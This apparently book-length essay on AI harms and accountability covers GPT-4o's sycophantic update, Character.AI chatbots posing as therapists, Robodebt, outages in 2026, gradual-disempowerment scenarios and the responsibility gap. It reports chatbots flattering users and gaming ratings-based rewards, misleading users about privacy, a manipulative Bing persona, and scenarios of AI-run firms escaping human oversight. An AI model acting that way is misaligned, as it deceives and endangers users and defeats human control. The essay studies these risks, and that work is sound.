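In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

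OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

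The checks before release gave mixed results:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- Safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

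The A/B test was less independent than it seemed, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up ratings and had just trained the model to earn them. Flattering users could therefore improve the model's results on the test.

OpenAI had to decide whether to trust the good test results or the testers' unease. It writes that "we decided to launch the model", without naming anyone, and admits that this was the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

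ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed. If it seriously harmed one in 100,000, a rate invented here for illustration, that would be 5,000 of a week's users, but the true number could be far lower or higher.

### Character.AI and young users

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Its founders spoke openly about letting users decide what it was for, according to Dupré (2026), writing for Futurism, and many users, including teenagers, became emotionally attached to the chatbots. The service has more than 20 million monthly users, according to a court notice from a group of state attorneys general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Minors hold 2.1 million accounts, according to Hong's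 *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a chatbot had abused him sexually and emotionally and pushed him to kill himself. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also sued the company, saying its chatbots had harmed their children.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and the other families' cases, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

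Because of the settlements, no trial tested whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death. The evidence about what the chatbots would say is firmer. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that two consumer groups tested a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". The test shows that the service could mislead people about privacy and professional help, but not how often it did so or what happened to those who believed it.

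Garcia's case centred on two design choices. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her lawyers complained that the service had few or no ways to protect her son, or to tell an adult how often he talked to chatbots and what they discussed. She also objected that the chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist.

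The company could have added alerts without changing the product much, though some teenagers might then have confided in nobody. The second complaint is more fundamental, because the main attraction of a companion chatbot is talking to something that seems like a person. The company could still have stopped its chatbots from posing as therapists.

The attorneys general also allege that Character.AI marketed the service as harmless entertainment while knowing its chatbots posed serious safety risks. Their notice is not a court finding. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer and says the platform will keep operating.

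### Why causation is hard to show

Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time with chatbots, so a survey finding that heavy users are more distressed than other teenagers would not by itself show that chatbots caused the distress. Something else, such as bullying, may have caused both the distress and the heavy use.

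A randomised experiment can separate these explanations. A company could give one group of users a feature and withhold it from another, then compare how the two groups are doing months later. Companies already run experiments like this to measure ratings and usage. Measuring wellbeing takes longer, and a company that suspects a feature is dangerous should not assign children to it. It could instead test a change meant to protect them, such as a limit on daily use. When a company introduces a feature in some countries before others, researchers can also compare what happens in each, although other things may also have changed in those countries.

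Lawsuits and incident databases can show that a kind of harm exists, but not how common it is. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Jones quotes, describes Character.AI chatbots grooming users who were posing as minors. Such sources leave out unreported harm and don't count the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can work out a rate from them.

Even an excellent study may not show whether a product injured a particular person. Suppose a product raises the yearly rate of some injury from 10 to 12 per 100,000 users, and never prevents an injury. Of every twelve injured users, two would have been unharmed without the product, but nobody can tell which two. Each of the twelve can show only a one in six chance that the product was responsible, so the company could truthfully tell every one of them that it probably did not cause their injury. This makes liability difficult to establish,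 even when the total harm is well known.

### Robodebt

Some automated systems leave a record of each person they harm. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The scheme used only a simple calculation called income averaging, not a modern AI model.

The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. A student might earn A$13,000 in half a year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits, and could demand that she repay some of those benefits.

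The arithmetic was correct, but the assumption behind it was wrong for anyone whose income varied. An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry notes in The Conversation that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The report found that averaging was completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

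According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. These figures are compatible because the government did not collect every debt it claimed. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

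A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, showed that officials had made the important choices in the Robodebt scheme, although a person who received one false debt notice might reasonably have blamed a computer error. According to the summary of the commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

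They also had plenty of warning after it began. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. The government kept raising debts solely on that basis until November 2019.

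Catherine Holmes, the Robodebt royal commissioner, had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public interest. Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes her finding that the scheme traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

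The money was fairly easy to trace because each debt had a notice and an amount, but the effect on people's health was harder to establish. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Their evidence is a strong reason to take the harm seriously, though it cannot show how many people would have lived without the scheme.

### The outages of November 2026

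Robodebt was a case in which many separate complaints had one cause. It is also possible to see a common cause where there is none. In November 2026 a run of technology failures led many people to suspect that somebody was behind them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe seven failures in seven days:

| Date | Organisation | What the organisation or officials said |
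|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
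| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its failure. This doesn't prove the outages were unrelated, but unrelated events sometimes cluster. If newsworthy outages happened independently and averaged two a week, the chance of at least one week in the year with seven or more would be about one in five. Journalists may also report smaller failures, such as Marriott's sign-in trouble, when readers are already worried about larger ones.

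AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. Researchers had recently used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had failed to restart properly after this patching. The disruption lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). However, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw being patched.

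If AI did find the flaw, it was being used for a good purpose, and the people installing the fix had good reason to hurry. Refusing to patch would have prevented the outage but left the system open to attack. Matishak reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026) that officials who testified to Congress blamed the wider run of failures on emerging AI capabilities, ageing equipment and more frequent patching. Those conditions could make many outages more likely even if no outage caused another, but seven failures in a week are far too few to measure the effect.

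### Release as a choice about harm

For OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update, the answer to four of the five questions is clearly yes. OpenAI made a recorded choice, had the authority to refuse, could have delayed the release to investigate, and would have prevented any harm from the update by keeping the old version. The case falls short on knowledge of the stakes, because staff were weighing good ratings against a vague feeling that the model's personality was off and did not think they were deciding whether to harm some of their users.

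OpenAI later said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. This policy gives a tester's unease more weight and requires someone to consider harm before approving an update. It does not provide an estimate of *p*, so they will still sometimes have to decide on weak evidence, knowing only that the number of users is huge.

Character.AI is harder to judge because the company made many choices over several years about which ages to admit, what the chatbots could claim to be and when to alert an adult. It had the authority and time to choose differently each time, but whether it knew the stakes is disputed. If the attorneys general are right, it had a decision point every time it considered a safeguard and rejected it. Refusing to serve minors would have prevented harm to them on its own platform, although some would have found another chatbot. Every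 new owner of the platform must also decide whether to serve minors, with much more warning.

For Robodebt, the answer to the third question changed over time. In 2015, an official who thought the scheme would recover real overpayments might not have understood how many false debts it would create, though this is a weak excuse for those who knew of the early doubts about its legality. By the end of 2016, the criticism was public. Ministers and senior officials could have suspended the scheme on any working day for the next three years and prevented every false debt it had yet to raise. Continuing it was much closer to knowingly choosing harm than starting it had been, even if no one wanted to take money from people who did not owe it.

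An individual user usually cannot determine the overall outcome. Someone who stops using a flattering chatbot avoids the danger to themselves but leaves the total harm almost unchanged. Each thumbs-up in the GPT-4o case was also a small choice by someone who liked an answer and did not know that similar ratings would help change the model for everyone.

A release that is likely to hurt someone can still be justified, because benefits multiply in the same way as harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed 12,000 people a week but helped 120,000 others to get urgent medical care, withdrawing it could do more damage than keeping it available. Drug regulators face this problem when they approve a medicine with rare but dangerous side effects. They know that some patients will probably suffer, and although they cannot say which ones, they treat approval as a decision about harm.

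AI developers can do the same if they estimate the harm before release, look for it afterwards and decide in advance what would make them withdraw the product. Withdrawal works best when people can easily go back to what they had before. OpenAI could undo its update in about a day because the old version of GPT-4o still existed, but an institution that has spent years replacing its staff with AI may no longer have the staff it needs to go back.

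## Gradual loss of human influence

If most institutions replaced their staff with AI and could not easily go back, people might slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It is the best candidate for a catastrophe that nobody decides to cause, because it does not require a war, a malicious user or an AI that tries to seize power.

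### Decisive and accumulative risk

Writers on existential risk have usually pictured the end of civilisation as a single event. The philosopher Toby Ord counted only one "decisive event" as an existential catastrophe, not a series of events whose combined effect is bad. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, agrees with Ord that an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover, but argues that it could build up slowly.

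Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI abruptly causes a catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over years until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Ord had described climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices, and Kasirzadeh applies the same reasoning to AI.

In her account, a disturbance starts in one part of society, spreads to others and grows as they react to it. For example, a government might expand AI surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance. Each round weakens the democratic institutions that society would need in order to handle the next problem.

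An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone noticing a turning point. Suppose shocks of size *s* or larger occur once every *s* years on average, and society can absorb anything smaller than 100. A shock too large to absorb then occurs once a century on average. If AI harms lower the limit by 2 each year, it falls to 20 after 40 years, and such shocks then occur once every 20 years on average. But the first year's harm raises the yearly risk only from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent, so nobody who approved it would think they were deciding whether civilisation survives.

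Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

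Somebody presumably chose to launch that cyberattack and could have prevented the blackout by refusing. But the attacker might not have known that society could no longer recover, and a society that fragile would probably have collapsed after some other shock.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

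### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that does not need a final shock. The paper gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people, so they cannot neglect people completely. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without that dependence.

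In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. People mostly earn money by making things that others want, then spend it on things they want themselves.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged them to provide public education and extend political rights. They contrast this with "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

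Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through them. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Many harmful beliefs survived, but there was a limit to how destructive they could be.

### How AI could remove the need for people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, leaving them few jobs to move to. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Automation can also speed itself up, because people have less reason to learn a skill that a machine may soon have, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

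In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. As an invented example, suppose people direct 99 per cent of spending today and AI systems direct 1 per cent. If human spending grows by 3 per cent a year and AI spending by 20 per cent, the two are about equal after 30 years. After 50 years, people spend more than four times as much as they do now, but less than 5 per cent of the total. Most people might feel that things had gone well.

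In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

In culture, AI can produce, pass on and respond to ideas, so an idea no longer needs human believers to spread. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Unrelated models can now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern lasted partly because models reproduce it easily.

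A government that could tax AI companies would depend less on productive citizens. Automated police and armies would also replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the governments that regulate them and the voters who choose those governments, so the economy, culture and the state may not correct one another. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies that profit from replacing people could likewise spend some of that profit on making replacement more acceptable.

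Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can meet their basic needs, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more control over the state would help only if AI had not already distorted what they wanted.

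This step in the argument is important but also one of the least tested. If governments and economies influence each other, a distorted economy can corrupt a government, but a healthy government can also repair the economy. Kulveit and colleagues show how safeguards could fail, but not that the harmful effects would be stronger than the helpful ones.

### Why each adopter acts reasonably

Humans could gradually lose influence without anyone wanting that to happen. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, describes how this might begin. A financial firm's AI trades better than its competitors' staff, and a politician with AI advisers wins an election. These early adopters gain power, so others copy them. Years later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual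 disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same pressure in public institutions, which come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and "rationally optimize it away".

The incentive to replace people with AI can be strong even when everybody ends up worse off. Suppose 100 firms can each replace their human managers with AI. A firm that does so gains 10 but costs every firm, including itself, 0.5, perhaps because customers have less to spend. Replacing its managers therefore leaves the firm 9.5 better off, whatever the others do. But if all 100 do it, each gains 10 and loses 50, which leaves it 40 worse off than if none had.

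A firm that refuses while the other 99 go ahead gives up 9.5 and reduces everyone's loss only from 50 to 49.5. If it then goes bankrupt and an automated rival takes its customers, even that small benefit may disappear. A rule that bound all 100 firms would save each of them 40, but no firm can make one alone.

### Critch and Russell's classification

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. It uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, and the first "no" determines the harm's category.

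| Question | Category if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

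If all five answers are yes, the harm counts as state weaponisation. OpenAI's 2025 update that made its chatbot flatter users would probably count as "worse than expected". Character.AI's chatbots would count as wilful indifference if the attorneys general are right about what the company knew.

Critch and Russell's example of diffused responsibility is the flash crash of 2010, in which programs from many companies interacted. They use the phrase more broadly than psychologists do, to cover any harm for which no single group is mainly accountable, whether or not anyone held back in the hope that somebody else would act.

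The first question has a weakness because it covers only who created the technology, not who used it. If one company built an AI system and 10,000 others used it to replace their staff, the harm would have an identifiable creator, even though each of the others decided separately to use the system.

Critch and Russell illustrate this category with a story about a "production web". Software companies sell AI assistants that advise managers, and managers find that the assistants can do nearly all their work. Another product automates engineering and improves the assistants. Firms that keep people in important roles cannot match their rivals' prices, so they either automate or close. Products get cheaper, most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments, and the quality of life rises in almost every country.

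Automated firms prefer to deal with one another because they all negotiate quickly. Eventually, firms in mining, construction, energy, freight and manufacturing supply everything the others need without human involvement. Auditors cannot follow what the firms are doing, and even their boards cannot tell whether they still serve people. By the time it is clear that they do not, people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

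Some parts of this fictional story are easier to believe than others. Competition already pushes firms to automate, and Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or regulate. But the story also assumes robots that can maintain an entire industrial economy, and governments that fail to act for years while auditors report that they cannot understand the firms' accounts. It ends with humanity trying to agree on when and how to shut the firms down, which people can still do if they act together and accept losses.

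### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios are implausible because the people in them put up little resistance. He accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In his reading, their feedback loops only make things worse while the public only watches.

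People have resisted technology that threatened their work before, which suggests they may also resist losing influence to AI. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a single worldwide decline in human influence is unlikely. He also predicts that some people will depend on AI for their living and defend it, while others will lose their work and organise against it.

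Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to change how it develops. Warnings about disempowerment might then help prevent it. A mass movement could also create a decision where there was none, by forcing a government to choose openly between restricting AI and letting it spread.

Jedlička is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, taxes and stronger democracy as remedies. They say less about organised revolt, beyond suggesting that AI could help governments predict and suppress it. They answer the point about different countries by arguing that if some limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least.

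His historical examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the early machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct impact, that governments can crush a revolt and become stronger, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people will have the most power to resist while AI still needs them, which is also when the harm is hardest to see.

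### Whether leaders would let it happen

The researcher Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. He accepts that most people could lose influence, but does not see why everyone would. If AI did all the work, the profits would go to the owners of capital, who are human. People with money would still decide which films and ideas succeed. The leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would probably remain in charge, and if their AI systems were truthful, they would get plenty of warning.

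Davidson concludes that convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a small group holding most of the power. He roughly guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is wiser than they are and shares their goals.

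Jan Kulveit answered him in the comments below the notes, arguing that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it, so people who live on investments or state payments depend heavily on the state. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, added that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still earn a wage, but may not otherwise. Kulveit also argued that people may have little say over income collected in their name. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for "His Majesty", but the king no longer decides how it is spent.

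Kulveit replied that what people read and watch shapes what they want, so whoever produces most of it has power over them even without much money. He also expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, possibly against the wishes of the person nominally in charge. Davidson asked why that person would not notice and change the AI's goals, a good question that Kulveit's examples do not fully answer.

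They also disagree about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument holds even if AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, made a similar case to Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers often reduce the argument to a more familiar story. Some may, but Davidson considers the argument in detail and builds a version that he finds more convincing than he expected. In that version, hundreds of companies compete, people adopt beliefs that justify what they do, and they increasingly prefer AI that does not tell them unpleasant truths.

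Opinions on how likely this is vary widely, and nobody has good data to settle the question. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss of control, whereas Davidson sees it mainly as a useful way to think about other risks.

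Davidson has the stronger argument about the people at the top, because Kulveit and colleagues never describe in detail how a president with truthful advisers would lose power. But his alternative would still be a catastrophe for almost everyone else. It would also have a decision point, because a small group would know what was happening and could stop it, though that same group would benefit from it.

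### Noticing in time

Davidson also argues that people can deal with disempowerment as it emerges. They might recognize a coup or an AI takeover only when it is too late to respond, but a gradual process gives them years to study it, with increasingly capable AI to help.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that the pressures on each institution affect the others, so people may lose the means to respond while still arguing about whether to respond. Limiting AI also means giving up some of its benefits, and the larger those benefits are, the harder companies will try to get around the limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that people may not detect small losses of control over military systems until they have given up their authority.

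A slow process is easier to study than a sudden one, but people have to act while they still have influence. Governments could act on early signs, such as falling wages or automated police forces, without waiting for proof that the whole process is under way. It is much less certain that voters would accept large sacrifices on that evidence, especially if AI was making most of them richer.

### The hidden decisive step

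Kulveit's example of the British king drew another objection from a reader, who pointed out that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, the American colonies won their independence by war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up the rest of their power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. By analogy, AI would have to seize some countries by force before the others surrendered to it, which is much closer to a takeover than to a gradual decline.

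This objection is strong against the analogy but weaker against the theory. Kings fought because they could see they were losing power to a rival, whereas a company that replaces its accountants with AI gets something it wants and has no rival to fight.

But the objection does draw attention to some large steps that the theory passes over quickly. A legislature or a court would probably have to allow AI systems to own wealth in their own right. Somebody would have to approve an automated army before a government could stop depending on its soldiers. These decisions would come early in the process, but an identifiable body would make each of them on a particular date, with time for debate. Refusing to automate the army might preserve an important check on the government even if every company in the country had automated its offices.

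### Signs so far

If the gradual loss of human influence had gone far, workers' share of national income should have fallen sharply, but the figures Kulveit and colleagues give show no such fall. This is only partly reassuring, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Some evidence supports individual steps. The US Army's experience with the Maven targeting system shows that an army can do one task with far fewer people, but it does not show that the government has become less responsive to its citizens.

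*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, looks for a smaller and more personal form of disempowerment, in which relying on an AI distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own. Following an AI's advice does not count by itself, since the advice may be good. The study connects this to gradual disempowerment through competition. If people working with AI make choices that do not reflect human values but still outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want. The study distinguishes its findings from the more permanent and pervasive loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

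*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested in simulations whether an AI that helps one person can reduce a bystander's ability to act. The result depended heavily on the assistant's objective. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the generated settings. When it tried to increase its user's power to act, the figure was 27 per cent. Making the assistant more capable did not always make the outcome worse for the bystander. The simulations show that an assistant can serve one person while disempowering another, but not how often this happens in a real economy.

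Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture it produces and the complexity of new laws. None would be enough alone, because a company might let AI make thousands of decisions and still be able to overrule it, or keep a human signature on every decision but have nobody left who understands them. A more direct test would be whether institutions that need fewer people also become less willing to do what people ask. Researchers could compare government departments before and after they automate, for example by measuring how often citizens win appeals. Such a study would have to allow for other changes, such as budget cuts, but it would test the main claim in a way that the current evidence does not.

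### Whether any refusal would matter

The answers to the five questions are very different for gradual disempowerment than for a nuclear launch. People may have decades to respond to gradual disempowerment, while a president warned of incoming missiles has perhaps six minutes. But the president has clear authority to act, whereas nobody has authority over the whole process of disempowerment.

The outcome is still open at many moments, and none of them is obviously the last. Critch and Russell write that their characters find it difficult to perceive the turning point. If there is a threshold after which people cannot recover their influence, they might pass it on a day when nothing unusual happens.

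The people and institutions making these choices have authority only over their own part. A chief executive can decide whether to automate one company, and a parliament can regulate one country. Their knowledge is also limited. Since at least 2025, anyone who looked could have read about the general danger, but a manager who buys accounting software cannot know whether it will contribute to a catastrophe.

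The answer to the fifth question depends on who refuses. For a single customer, worker or ordinary company, it is almost certainly no, because others would carry on and the refuser might lose money. For a large government, it may be yes where its own citizens are concerned, if it can bear the economic cost and its rivals do not become strong enough to dictate terms. A joint refusal by the United States and China would matter much more, since they control most of the world's computing power for AI.

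How concentrated AI is therefore matters a great deal. If a few companies and two governments control the most capable systems, their leaders could meet, understand the stakes and agree to slow down. Like Truman in 1945, they would face a decision even if they had not ordered the harm. If thousands of organisations can build or copy such systems, no meeting could include everyone whose agreement was needed. Concentration makes it easier to agree to slow down, but it also makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

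## Who is responsible when no one chose the harm

If thousands of organisations each contribute a little to a catastrophe, people will still want to know who is to blame. The answer matters for prevention as well as punishment, because companies take more care when they expect to be held responsible for the results.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible, which he called the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming either the person at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each person by what they caused and what they chose.

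Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies this approach to large organisations. A person is responsible for an outcome if their action or inaction helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson accepts few excuses, and rejects ignorance that was deliberate or negligent. Even an oil executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a procedure cannot plead ignorance if the executive should have known such mistakes were likely, for instance because the team had strong incentives to finish quickly.

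Officials who claim they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Aristotle gave the example of a captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship, and who is still making a choice. Perhaps American regulators had to allow risky deep-water drilling, but they could have required the companies to spend more on safety.

These tests identify more responsible people than organisations tend to admit, but Thompson accepts that those people may not be responsible for all of the harm. The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico followed mistakes by managers, engineers and regulators in several organisations. Even if a court blamed each of them fairly, the damage might exceed what they could be held responsible for, separately or together.

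Blaming only the organisation also has a drawback. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and wrote sentences such as "Information was not shared". Thompson objects that anyone who wants to prevent another attack needs to know who failed to share the information, because otherwise they cannot tell whose job to change.

### The responsibility gap

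In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, meaning that they can do harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. We normally hold manufacturers or operators responsible for a machine because they can control and predict it. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its manufacturer and operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept the gap.

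Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would make its own choices. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

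Several philosophers disagree. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for every death. Daniel Tigard denied that there is a gap, arguing that people's several ways of holding one another responsible can cope with new technology. Peter Königs asked why a gap would be so bad if it existed.

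The critics are right that lack of control over a machine does not excuse the decision to use it. If Sparrow's officer knew that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, he chose to take that risk, even if he did not choose to kill prisoners. Thompson applies the same standard to the oil executive. Under this standard, the responsibility gap covers only harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. The officer is responsible for taking an unreasonable risk, which is usually a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners.

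### Sixty firms out of a hundred

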